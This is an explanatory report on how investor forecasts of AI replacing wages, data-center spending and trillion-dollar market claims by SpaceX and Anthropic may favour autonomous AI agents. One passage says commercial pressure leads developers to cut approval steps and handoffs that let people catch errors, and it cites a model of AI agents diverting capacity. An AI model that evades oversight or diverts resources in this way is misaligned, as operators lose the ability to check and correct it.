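# How investment in replacing human labor favors autonomous AI systems

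## How funding can shape what AI systems are built to do

Investors increasingly value artificial intelligence (AI) companies on a forecast that AI will earn money that employers now pay as wages. Employers spend far more on staff than on software, so a developer whose product can do an employee's work has a much larger market than one who sells that employee a tool. *Input Coffee, Output Code* (Rampell, 2024), an early statement of the argument from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares about $300 billion a year spent on business software with many trillions spent on white-collar labor. The same forecast helps justify capital spending (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and their chips.

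Money on this scale may also influence which products exist. A young company that attracts venture capital can hire more engineers and salespeople and spend longer looking for customers. If investors keep favoring products that can finish work without a person, those products will become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. It is hard to establish whether this selection pressure goes beyond what users and buyers want, because investors who had correctly predicted demand would fund the same companies.

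### Substitution, augmentation and autonomy

Labor substitution means using AI to do work in place of a paid person. Augmentation means using AI to help a person who still does the work and is responsible for it. Autonomy is a property of the AI system itself, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent here is software built around one or more AI models that takes actions, such as browsing the web or running code.

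Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The next levels are collaborator, who divides tasks with the agent; consultant, who gives feedback while the agent plans and acts; approver; and observer. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on simple jobs. If autonomy followed automatically from capability, funding could do little to influence it separately.

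A system can be autonomous without replacing anyone. *Services*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia that argues for selling finished work instead of tools, gives the example of supplier negotiations. Most large companies negotiate seriously with only the top fifth of their suppliers, because staff time spent on the rest would not pay for itself. An agent that negotiated with all the others would be doing work that nobody did before.

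AI that assists workers can also reduce the number of jobs. If software drafts replies for support workers to approve, eight people might handle the calls that used to occupy ten, so the employer would need two fewer people. In *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami (2026) surveyed 150 senior decision-makers at large companies for the venture firm Madrona. Of these, 27 percent reported slowing or freezing hiring because AI had made existing staff more productive, 15 percent reported a net reduction in headcount, and 42 percent, the largest group, reported stable headcount with rewritten jobs. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, distinguishes five kinds of technological change and counts only one, the creation of new tasks that call for human expertise, as unambiguously good for workers.

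Layoffs at a company that invests in AI don't always mean that AI has replaced the workers. Meta told staff in 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, partly to offset its other investments, according to Rogelberg in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’*. In such cases, savings on payroll can help pay for AI before it has taken over any of the work.

### From wage forecasts to product design

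Investors influence product design through the total addressable market (TAM), a figure that most startups present when they raise money. TAM is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every sale in its market, and it depends heavily on how the company defines that market. For example, a company can count what businesses spend on accounting software if it describes its product as software, or what they spend on accountants' salaries if it describes the product as an accountant.

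*SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (Torrijos and Hernandez, 2026), a note for clients of the market data firm PitchBook, traces the reasoning from wages to product features. It starts with per-seat pricing, in which the employer pays a fee for each person who uses the software, here $100 a month, or $1,200 a year. An employee who uses the software costs $75,000. A product that took over the employee's routine work could charge $10,000 a year, about eight times the old fee, and the employer would still save $66,200.

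The saving depends on the employer no longer paying the salary. But Torrijos and Hernandez also expect the employee to stay and move to work that brings in more revenue. In that case, the employer still pays the $75,000, and any gain has to come from the new work. The example also leaves out the cost of checking the software's output. Even so, an investor could prefer the $10,000 product if only part of the saving is real.

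Software vendors have another reason to move away from per-seat pricing. As Rampell pointed out, a customer needs fewer seats if the software acts on its own or makes each person ten times more productive. Either way, the vendor loses revenue because its product works. Outcome-based pricing, which charges for each completed result, such as a solved customer complaint, avoids this loss.

Torrijos and Hernandez therefore advise venture capital firms to fund agents that carry out whole workflows autonomously, and to judge them by units of work completed instead of daily active users. Jason Lemkin, who invests in business software, writes in SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) that he will not back a company selling agents to businesses unless it draws on budgets beyond software. He also looks for contracts at least twice the size of those that older competitors get. He does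 not mention autonomy in these criteria. But his own business, which runs on 3 people and more than 20 agents, paid for the agents by leaving jobs unfilled, and he concludes that any vendor who wanted that money had to take over work people were doing.

Torrijos and Hernandez advise founders to build "an invisible worker, not a visible tool" and to treat less time spent in the application as a good sign. Investors call a product a copilot if it is sold as a tool to the person who does the work, and an autopilot if it delivers the finished work to whoever needs it. The measures of success change too. A common one in customer service is the resolution rate, the share of cases counted as solved without a human agent. When the AI system hands a case to a person, that rate falls, even if the handoff was the right thing to do. A team that tunes its product to raise the rate will tend to produce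 a more autonomous system, even if nobody on the team has an opinion about replacing workers.

Not all investors share the thesis. InternetUA's *«Люди стали дешевшими за програмне забезпечення»* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Andreessen Horowitz itself published the view of George Sivulka, chief executive of the AI company Hebbia, that people had become cheaper than software and that AI was creating more jobs than it removed. Advice to investors is also weaker evidence than records of where the money went, because it shows only a motive.

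A developer who earns money only when a system finishes the work has commercial reasons to let it act longer, ask less and hold wider permissions. A question takes up the customer's time and may end in a handoff that earns nothing, and a system without permission to issue a refund cannot close a case that needs one. This matters for safety because people also catch mistakes when a system has to stop for an answer or a permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic counts such stops as an important form of oversight. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the rule about who must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. Dropping the approval step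 therefore risks little for a draft email and potentially a great deal for a payment. Markets may supply some discipline. In the economic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), prices can discourage AI agents from diverting capacity, though risks common to many firms weaken the effect.

### Users, buyers and served customers

"Demand" for an AI product can mean what any of three parties wants. The user works with the AI, the buyer is the organization that pays for it, and the served customer receives the service. When an airline's support agent uses AI to look up bookings and draft replies, the support agent is the user, the airline is the buyer, and the passenger on the phone is the served customer. The support agent may want to hand off the lookups but keep the difficult conversations. The airline wants a lower cost per call without more complaints. The passenger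 wants a new flight and may not care whether a person or the AI arranges it, unless the AI makes a mistake and the passenger can't reach a person.

If the airline switches from a copilot to an autopilot, the support agent is no longer involved, and the passenger, who had no say in the purchase, deals with the AI directly. This removes the agent's feedback as a check on the product. When Fu and colleagues asked what had persuaded companies to move an AI product from trial to full deployment, 65 percent put strong adoption and feedback from users among their top three factors, compared with 49 percent for a clear financial return. A product that few employees use faces less of this feedback before full deployment.

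### Three explanations for autonomous products

One explanation for the move to autonomous products is that buyers want them. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), reports that 40 percent of respondents from large organizations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Buyers also seem more willing to pay for results than vendors are to sell them. In the Madrona survey, 33 percent preferred outcome-based pricing, but only 13 percent mainly encountered it.

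Competition among firms that buy AI could lead to too much automation even if no investors were involved. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose sales depend on workers' income, so automating reduces demand for all of them. Each firm still gains from automating because it cuts its own costs and takes sales from rivals. In the model, firms therefore automate more than is efficient, and better AI increases the excess.

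Companies that want more AI don't necessarily want AI that works alone, though. Of the 100 technology executives surveyed for Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026), 98 percent were raising their AI spending, but 70 percent had a person make the decisions or oversee the AI. Only 5 percent expected to deploy fully autonomous systems within the next 12 months. One percent expected AI mainly to replace human workflows, while 42 percent expected it mainly to manage or augment them, and most of the rest expected a mixture.

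Budget surveys also suggest that wages were not yet the main source of funds for AI. In the Madrona survey, 45 percent of companies had a new budget line for AI, 23 percent had moved money from hiring and 19 percent from software, which Fu and colleagues read as evidence against the talk of labor replacement. A survey by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, summarized by SaaStr, measured shares of spending instead of shares of companies. It found that 55 percent of added AI spending was new money, 22 percent came from software budgets and about 23 percent came from labor and other lines. But a company may well open a new budget line in the hope of saving on wages later, and neither survey can rule that out.

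Another explanation is that investors push these products ahead of demand. Torrijos and Hernandez believe something like this happened in early 2026, when, in their account, falling software share prices were forcing vendors to sell completed work roughly 18 months before the technology would be ready for full-scale use. They do not show how they arrived at 18 months. Acemoglu and colleagues make a broader case that AI that helps workers may be short of investment because of misaligned incentives among firms and developers, path dependence and an ideology that favors automation. Investors are at most one part of that account. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) draws on the economist Joshua Gans to object that nobody has clearly identified the market failure. A polluter leaves others to bear the damage, but it is much less obvious what the market is mispricing when a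 developer chooses automation. The objection is fair, because investors who favor automation are doing their job if it is worth more to customers.

AI systems may also have become more autonomous simply because models became able to do the work. Sequoia argues that AI once needed a professional to supply the judgment but no longer does in some fields. If capability were the whole cause, autonomy in use should jump whenever a better model comes out. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1 percent of stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that users were gaining trust and attempting harder tasks while the product improved. These explanations fit demand better than investor pressure. However, the evidence comes from one coding product, and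 the longest stretches shortened somewhat after mid-January.

Capability also helps explain why AI systems are built to work alone, but it depends partly on researchers' choices. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers steer AI toward replacing people when they build benchmarks that compare an AI working alone with a human working alone. Most such benchmarks reward confident answers and give no credit for asking a useful question. Models could therefore become better at working alone than with people, even if no investor asked for this.

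### Three tests of investor pressure

All of these causes can operate at once, so the useful evidence lies where they would lead to different results.

One test of whether funding shapes what AI systems are built to do is whether it comes before paid use. Some delay is normal, since venture capital exists to pay for products before they have customers. A long gap is more informative, especially if vendors redesign existing products for autonomy while few customers are paying for it. Even then, investors may have foreseen later demand, so timing alone is weak evidence.

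Testing whether funding goes to tasks that users do not want automated requires comparing records of what workers want, task by task, with records of what startups build. A mismatch would show that funding departs from what users want, but not that it departs from what buyers want, because an employer may be eager to automate a task that its staff would like to keep.

The pullback test is whether the push for autonomy continues when buyers or the customers they serve pull back. Suppose an airline that automated its phone line brings back human agents after passengers complain. If its vendor keeps removing handoffs to people, and investors keep rewarding the vendor for it, current demand cannot be the reason. Investors might be betting that the next model will win the airline back, so it matters how long the push lasts and whether the airline ever returns. If the vendor instead makes it easier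 to reach a person and keeps its funding, investors were responding to what customers wanted.

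## The data center build-out and the wages needed to pay for it

The companies building data centers for AI will need new revenue equal to the pay of many millions of workers. They could earn it without replacing those workers, but the amount they need affects which products they most want to sell.

### Spending and commitments in 2026

The largest builders are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, up 84 percent from a year earlier. Together they forecast spending $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year, up from a forecast of roughly $640 billion in January. Amazon plans to spend the most, about $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025. Its spending covers robots and satellites as well as AI, according to D'Innocenzio (2026)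 in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Their spending is already straining their cash. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's third-quarter capex equaled 121 percent of the cash its operations produced. In the same quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares.

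Capex also leaves out much of what the companies have promised to pay later. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) cites a Bloomberg tally that these four companies and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future payments, made up of $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Some of the contracts run for decades, and the total includes items such as content licenses. Adding the total to capex would count some spending twice, because an order for servers becomes capex when the servers arrive.

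Some of these promises are more or less firm than they look. Meta agreed to lease Hyperion, a huge data center in Louisiana, for four years from 2029, with options to extend to 20. The initial lease commits it to about $12.3 billion. But Meta promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves before the 20 years are up, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis relayed in 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026). Meta considers that payment unlikely and does not list it as a liability.

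### How much revenue the spending requires

A simple formula converts the capital into the yearly revenue that would pay for it:

R = K(r + 1/L)/m

K is the capital, r is the yearly return that investors require, and L is the number of years the assets last. Each year the owner has to earn rK for investors and set aside K/L to replace assets as they wear out. Electricity, staff and other running costs take part of the revenue, so the formula divides by m, the share left after those costs.

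Suppose the capital is $3.5 trillion, investors require 10 percent, the assets last 5 years and the margin is 60 percent. The owners need $350 billion a year for investors and $700 billion a year to replace the assets. To have that $1.05 trillion left after running costs, they need revenue of $1.75 trillion a year.

At $80,000 per worker, $1.75 trillion equals the pay of about 22 million workers. That assumes AI suppliers capture all of the saving, in which case employers would gain nothing by buying AI. If suppliers capture a fifth, employers have to save $5 for every $1 they spend, and the total saving has to equal the pay of about 109 million workers. *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026) puts the total number of jobs in the United States at 159 million, though the customers would be spread around the world.

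A fifth may be too high. In Torrijos and Hernandez's example of a $10,000 product and a $75,000 employee, the vendor captured about 13 percent of the salary. Vendors would need 175 million sales at that price to bring in $1.75 trillion. The vendor would also pass only part of its revenue on to the data center's owner.

The results are sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one input and keeps the rest of the illustration the same.

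| Change to the example | Revenue needed per year | Equivalent workers if suppliers capture all of the saving | Equivalent workers if they capture a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.75 trillion | 22 million | 109 million |
| Investors get no return | $1.17 trillion | 15 million | 73 million |
| Investors require 15 percent | $2.04 trillion | 26 million | 128 million |
| Assets last 3 years | $2.53 trillion | 32 million | 158 million |
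| Assets last 6 years | $1.56 trillion | 19 million | 97 million |
| Margin is 40 percent | $2.63 trillion | 33 million | 164 million |
| Capital is $730 billion, about one year's spending | $0.37 trillion | 5 million | 23 million |

Asset life is probably the most disputed input. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment, about 65 percent of its recent spending on technical infrastructure, generally last six years, while its data centers last seven to 40 years. Microsoft puts about three quarters of its capex into short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to Yicai's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). But a chip that still works can earn very little if newer chips do the same job with less electricity. Capex Watch's *The Trillion-Dollar Capex Bet* (2026), a commentator's interactive model, gives AI chips an economic life of three to five years. Using Alphabet's mix of assets and assuming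 buildings last 20 years lowers the example's figure to $1.32 trillion.

The formula also overstates the revenue required, because it applies the full return to K every year even though the owners recover part of their money along the way. With equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, a 10 percent return over five years would require revenue of about $1.54 trillion. On the other hand, the formula understates the requirement by treating every chip as earning money from the day the company buys it.

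### Published estimates and revenue so far

Capex Watch estimates that the AI sector needs $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion in annual revenue to break even on $3.5 trillion to $4 trillion of capital spending through 2030. The capital figure is plausible because five years at the rate the four largest builders forecast for 2026 would come to about $3.65 trillion, and they plan to increase their spending. Capex Watch compares the lower revenue figure with Microsoft's business that includes Office, LinkedIn and Dynamics. Microsoft reported $135.3 billion in revenue from that business in the year to March 2026, so the AI sector would need almost ten times as much.

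Ivezic, another commentator, arrives at $2.5 trillion a year. He equates this with 25 million or 250 million jobs, depending on how much of AI's value the suppliers keep. The range implies a saving of $100,000 per job, with suppliers keeping all of it in the first case and a tenth in the second. His total is close to what the formula gives when assets last three years.

In 2025, the asset manager PIMCO used a different method to reach $1.2 trillion. It calculated that $200 billion of servers, half in use at any time, could serve 4.9 billion people a month. If each person brought in $20 a month, the industry would earn about $1.2 trillion a year. PIMCO calculated that if all of this came from savings on labor, labor's share of US national income would have to fall by 4 percentage points. That share fell by 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when US manufacturing moved abroad.

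PIMCO's figure measures what the servers could earn if they had enough paying users, not what they must earn to break even. By the formula above, $200 billion of servers would break even at about $100 billion a year. Modest changes to PIMCO's assumptions also shift its estimate of capacity anywhere from 2 billion to 8 billion users.

According to EconoTimes' *AI investors differ on whether spending will pay off* (2026), an investor on a televised panel in November gave a larger number, saying that $7 trillion of projected spending would need about $6 trillion of AI revenue. The article doesn't identify the investor or the period over which the revenue would arrive. The formula gives $3.5 trillion a year for that much capital, so $6 trillion is very pessimistic if it is yearly and fairly mild if it is a total.

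The best available figures for actual revenue are for cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power, and they include ordinary storage and websites as well as AI. Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was bringing in revenue at a rate of $184 billion a year. In the quarter, Google Cloud took in $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*) and Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, $33.17 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct*). At these rates, the three together bring in about $440 billion a year, about 25% of the $1.75 trillion in the example.

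Revenue growth is probably a better guide to AI's contribution than total revenue. Over the year, the three businesses added about $39 billion of quarterly revenue, or nearly $160 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend about $590 billion on capex in 2026. Under the formula, that spending requires about $295 billion of revenue a year. The added revenue covers about half of that, even if AI accounts for all of the growth. This comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because many of the chips they bought in 2026 are not yet bringing in revenue. Still, revenue has to keep growing very fast. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion a year within five to 10 years.

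### Whether the revenue has to come from replaced workers

Estimates in units of workers' pay cover both AI that replaces workers and AI that makes them more productive, so they are easy to misread as forecasts of lost jobs. Saving each of 100 workers a tenth of their time frees as much labor as replacing 10 of them. (If output per hour rises by 10 percent and the amount of work stays the same, the saving is slightly smaller, about nine workers' time.) Similarly, the pay of 22 million workers equals a tenth of the pay of 220 million.

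So the total alone does not require replacing workers. But small gains are enough only if suppliers capture most of the saving. If they capture a fifth, a 10 percent gain would have to reach almost 1.1 billion workers earning $80,000, about seven times the number of jobs in the United States. If AI reached only 220 million workers, it would have to save each of them half their time. Employers who saved that much would probably keep fewer people, unless they could sell far more of what those people produce.

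Replacing workers is also easier to charge for, because the saving shows up in the payroll. If a tool saves 100 people 48 minutes a day each, the employer has no extra money until it hires fewer people or sells more. A vendor that needs large contracts soon would therefore rather sell a system that replaces workers, even if the time-saving tool frees the same amount of labor.

Employers may be able to save on wages without cutting jobs or hours. Capex Watch points out that a credible replacement weakens workers' bargaining position before it displaces anyone, so employers could keep their staff and pay them less. Labor's share of output in US nonfarm business fell to 52.8 percent in 2026, about two points lower than at the end of 2024 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. The official release doesn't attribute any of the decline to AI, and many other factors affect the share.

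Some of the revenue will come from sources unrelated to labor, such as consumer subscriptions. At $20 a month, a billion subscribers would bring in $240 billion a year, or 14 percent of the $1.75 trillion. Covering the full amount would take 7.3 billion subscribers, nearly everyone on Earth.

Advertising is already a bigger business. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Search earned $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Meta took in $64.6 billion, nearly all of it from ads (Meta, 2026), and Amazon's ad business earned $19.64 billion, according to *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (Xinhua, 2026). At that rate, the three businesses earn about $590 billion a year. But most of this revenue existed before the build-out and already pays for other things, so only the increase, almost $90 billion a year, can help pay for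 the new data centers. AI caused an unknown part of that increase, and it may also reduce ad revenue. Google Search's growth slowed from 17 percent to 12 percent in one quarter, and some investors fear that AI is drawing people away from search.

If a billion people subscribed and AI earned the whole $90 billion increase in advertising, about $1.4 trillion of the $1.75 trillion would still have to come from elsewhere, mostly from businesses. Businesses could get that money from labor savings, other savings or sales of things that do not exist yet, such as drugs discovered with AI. PIMCO believes that new ideas and products will have to supply a large part of AI's value, because it considers the fall in labor's share that its calculation otherwise implies so drastic. That is a reason to hope for discoveries, but it is not evidence of how much they will earn.

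### What executives say the spending is for

On their autumn earnings calls, executives mostly justified the spending by pointing to demand for computing. Jassy said customers were "gobbling" up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Neither mentioned wages in these remarks, and neither did Mark Zuckerberg when he described Meta's aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone", a phrase that suggests a consumer product more than a replacement for office staff.

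Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that Microsoft had a new sales pitch for its AI services, which was that businesses using them won't need as many employees. Holmes wrote that most companies had avoided making this argument openly because they feared damage to their reputation and political attacks, but that tech companies were becoming blunter as customers doubted the value of AI. The pitch is good evidence of what Microsoft thinks will persuade buyers, but weaker evidence of why it builds data centers, since a sales team will try whatever argument works. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was still telling investors that the company designs AI to empower people.

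Nadella said that charging for consumption as well as seats increases Microsoft's total addressable market, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. He said that as agents take on higher-value work, they open up "business-funded demand", with spending tied to the value they deliver. He didn't say which budgets would fund this demand. They could include money that now pays for staff, but he could also have meant marketing or research budgets.

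Data center owners have a reason to favor autonomous agents even if those agents save no wages. People can read and type only so much in a day, while an agent that works unattended can use computing power around the clock. In 2025, PIMCO observed that filling the capacity it had calculated would require either more than half the world's population to use AI on US servers, or agents and other automated users to make up much of the demand.

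Microsoft's figures suggest that agents are starting to bring in revenue. The number of customers paying by use for its Copilot assistant rose by more than 75 percent in one quarter. On GitHub, its platform for programmers, agent features more than doubled their use of paid credits. These payments are evidence that demand explains the growth. Future growth will be harder to interpret because Microsoft is preparing to turn on usage-based billing by default for some Copilot licenses.

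### Who drives the spending

Chris Wood, the global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the most likely long-term outcome of the boom is massive capital destruction in the United States, according to Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*. He argues that cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download, could turn AI models into a commodity and take away the profits that American companies are counting on. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, told Shontell that this argument was illogical when demand was so strong that Alphabet was short of capacity.

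Both could be right, because Porat was talking about how much computing customers want now and Wood about what they will pay for it later. A data center can be full and still lose money. In the example above, running costs take 40 cents of each dollar of revenue. If prices halve and running costs stay the same, computing that sold for a dollar brings in 50 cents but still costs 40 cents to run, so the margin falls from 60 percent to 20. The owners would then need $5.25 trillion in revenue a year instead of $1.75 trillion. But costs have been falling too, and an investor on the November panel said the cost of running AI models was falling faster than the price, which would raise margins.

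Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted business revenue for services it has yet to deliver, 73 percent more than a year earlier. Contracts are much stronger evidence of demand than forecasts, but some of the largest cloud customers are AI developers, who pay for computing partly with money from investors. These developers are ordering computing because they expect to find customers, and they may be as optimistic as the companies building the data centers.

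A third view holds managers responsible for the build-out. Hoffman (2026), in *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them*, argues that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, are "spending themselves into oblivion". If so, shareholders restrain the build-out, and pressure from investors is not to blame for it.

The market's response in October partly supports this. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent the day after its results, and Amazon's by about 7 percent. Microsoft's rose by about 4 percent after it reported strong growth and lower capex than analysts had predicted. Alphabet and Amazon had also missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, so AI spending was not the only reason for the falls. Neither company cut its spending plans for 2026, and both said they would spend more in 2027.

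Investors as a group still support the build-out. They bought Alphabet's new shares and notes, and by some estimates private lenders have more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies. The build-out seems to depend on managers who want to spend, customers who want more computing and investors who keep providing money despite their complaints. It is hard to say which group matters most.

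AI companies will probably still need revenue from their data centers even if shareholders lose interest in replacing workers. Alphabet alone has commitments of $1.08 trillion that extend past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. A company that has promised to pay for that much capacity loses money when the capacity sits idle, so it has a reason to promote agents that run for hours without a person.

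## The trillion-dollar markets claimed by SpaceX and Anthropic

In 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic both set out to hold an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. SpaceX estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion a year, and Anthropic was reportedly preparing a figure above $30 trillion. Both figures are at least 16 times the $1.75 trillion of yearly revenue in the data center example.

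SpaceX took most of its claimed market from an estimate of the whole digital economy, which has little to do with wages. Anthropic reportedly started from the work that AI could do, which is much closer to how investors reason when they expect AI to replace labor.

### How SpaceX reached $28.5 trillion

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. It published its plans for an IPO on May 20. Fortune (2026) reported that day that SpaceX claimed to have found "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, explains how the company calculated each part of that market.

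| Market | Claimed size per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | The whole digital economy in 2026 |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 104 million AI chips, rented out 80 percent of the time at $3.33 an hour |
| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 1.8 billion households at an average of $31 a month, plus businesses and governments |
| AI subscriptions | $760 billion | About 5.5 billion people aged 10 and over at an average of $12 a month |
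| Starlink Mobile | $740 billion | 8 billion connected devices at an average of $8 a month |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | All digital advertising in 2025 |
| Space | $370 billion | Spacecraft, launches and related services in 2025 |

Most of these calculations multiply the number of conceivable customers by a price. A total addressable market is meant to count everyone who could buy, even though no company will sell an AI subscription to everyone over the age of nine. Companies can still choose optimistic assumptions. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimates Starlink's market at $129 billion, about a twelfth of SpaceX's figure. It objects that SpaceX assumes Starlink can compete credibly with established telecom companies everywhere.

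The infrastructure figure combines a demand forecast for 2030 with chip rental prices from 2025. Those prices had already fallen from about $8 an hour in early 2023, according to *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, an analysis of the filing by capefearadvisors in a financial newsletter. If they fell further to $1.75, the infrastructure figure would shrink from $2.4 trillion to about $1.3 trillion.

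Even large errors in the estimates for these markets have little effect on the total, because enterprise applications make up 80 percent of it. SpaceX describes enterprise applications as AI products that automate routine mental tasks, help with research and generate content and code. As capefearadvisors found and the filing confirms, SpaceX used an estimate of this market from the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) rather than adding up spending on business software or the pay of office workers. The DCO is an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia and five other countries founded in 2020.

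The DCO defines the digital economy as all economic activity that relies on digital technologies or is enabled or significantly enhanced by them. The newsletter capefearadvisors reads this as including online retail, streaming and the entire telecom industry. To win that whole market, SpaceX would have to collect everything those businesses earn, which is far more than they would ever pay for software. The newsletter estimates the enterprise software market at $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2030, so SpaceX's figure is at least 16 times as large.

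SpaceX also counts some markets twice. The DCO's definition explicitly includes cloud services and digital connectivity, but SpaceX adds separate figures for AI infrastructure and Starlink.

SpaceX's explanation of its enterprise figure attributes $22.7 trillion to the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), but the DCO's *Digital Economy Expected to Grow 9.5% within the global economy* (2025) puts the digital economy at $28 trillion in 2026, or 22 percent of world output. SpaceX probably lowered the number by 19 percent to exclude China and Russia, which it leaves out of its estimates and which together produce roughly that share of world output. Its explanation doesn't mention an adjustment, though. The original $28 trillion is also not very reliable, since the DCO bases it on the outlook of survey respondents.

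The figure includes some wages, because economic output consists largely of pay and profits. If workers receive half of the $22.7 trillion, roughly their share in US business, the figure includes about $11 trillion of pay. That would cover technicians who repair phone masts but not office workers at businesses outside the definition, so it gives almost no indication of how much labor AI could replace.

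The experts surveyed for the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Digital Economy Trends 2026* expect digital trends to increase company headcounts by an average of 2.4 percent over the next 12 to 18 months. The report does not forecast mass replacement of workers, but the experts worry that advances in AI could widen the gap between returns to capital and labor.

### What SpaceX tells investors about workers

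SpaceX's filing promises to augment workers, but it also describes products that could replace them. The company presents AI "not as a substitute for human minds" but as an amplifier of human ingenuity, and it expects office workers to become managers of autonomous agents. SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, are developing Macrohard, an agent platform designed to fully emulate digital workflows, from coding to management and entire business processes. If Macrohard worked as planned, a customer could use it as an autopilot. SpaceX also hopes AI will let smaller teams of experts make much faster progress, which could lead to more projects or fewer experts.

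In its filing, SpaceX predicts a shift from copilots to agentic systems and expects it to create much more demand for the computing that runs AI models. SpaceX owns large data centers and hopes to put more in orbit, so it has the same reason as the cloud companies to favor agents that run for hours. It also expects the industry to move toward AI that improves itself with minimal human intervention, which it says would use a great deal of computing.

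The $28.5 trillion market SpaceX claims suggests what the company thinks investors want to hear about, but it is poor evidence that they are paying for labor substitution. AI accounted for 17 percent of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 but 93 percent of its claimed market, and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) describes the company as marketing itself to IPO investors as an AI business.

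### Anthropic's reported $30 trillion

In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic reportedly based this figure on all the work that AI models could complete, instead of starting from a category such as business software. Venture capital firms had already begun estimating market size from wages instead of software budgets.

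The Journal published its report two months before Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Companies can revise such estimates before publishing them, so the report doesn't show that Anthropic made the claim in its filing.

Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture capital firm Backed VC, told Nolan that if a product does people's work from end to end, its market is essentially the labor market for that work. His interpretation goes further than the method the Journal described, because work that AI could complete might also include tasks it does alongside a person and tasks that nobody is currently paid to do. Still, $30 trillion is hard to reach without counting a great many existing jobs. It equals the pay of 375 million workers earning $80,000 each. World output is about $120 trillion, and if half of it goes to workers, $30 trillion is half of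 all the pay in the world.

More basically, wages overstate the market because employers won't pay AI companies everything they save. If AI companies captured 13 percent of $30 trillion in wages, the share the vendor captured in PitchBook's example, they would earn about $4 trillion. If they captured a fifth, they would earn $6 trillion. Either market would be enormous, but only about a fifth to an eighth the size of the reported one, and Anthropic would have to share it. Nolan reports Brunicki's warning that companies may switch to specialized models built on cheaper open-source systems.

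### What the figures reveal about future revenue

Anthropic's annualized revenue, its recent rate of sales projected over a full year, passed $65 billion at the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The $65 billion is about 0.2 percent of the estimated $30 trillion market. Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, which would be 0.7 percent, and even $1 trillion a year would be only 3.3 percent. The market estimate is compatible with all of these outcomes. An error of one percentage point in Anthropic's market share would change the revenue forecast by $300 billion, which is more than the company's target.

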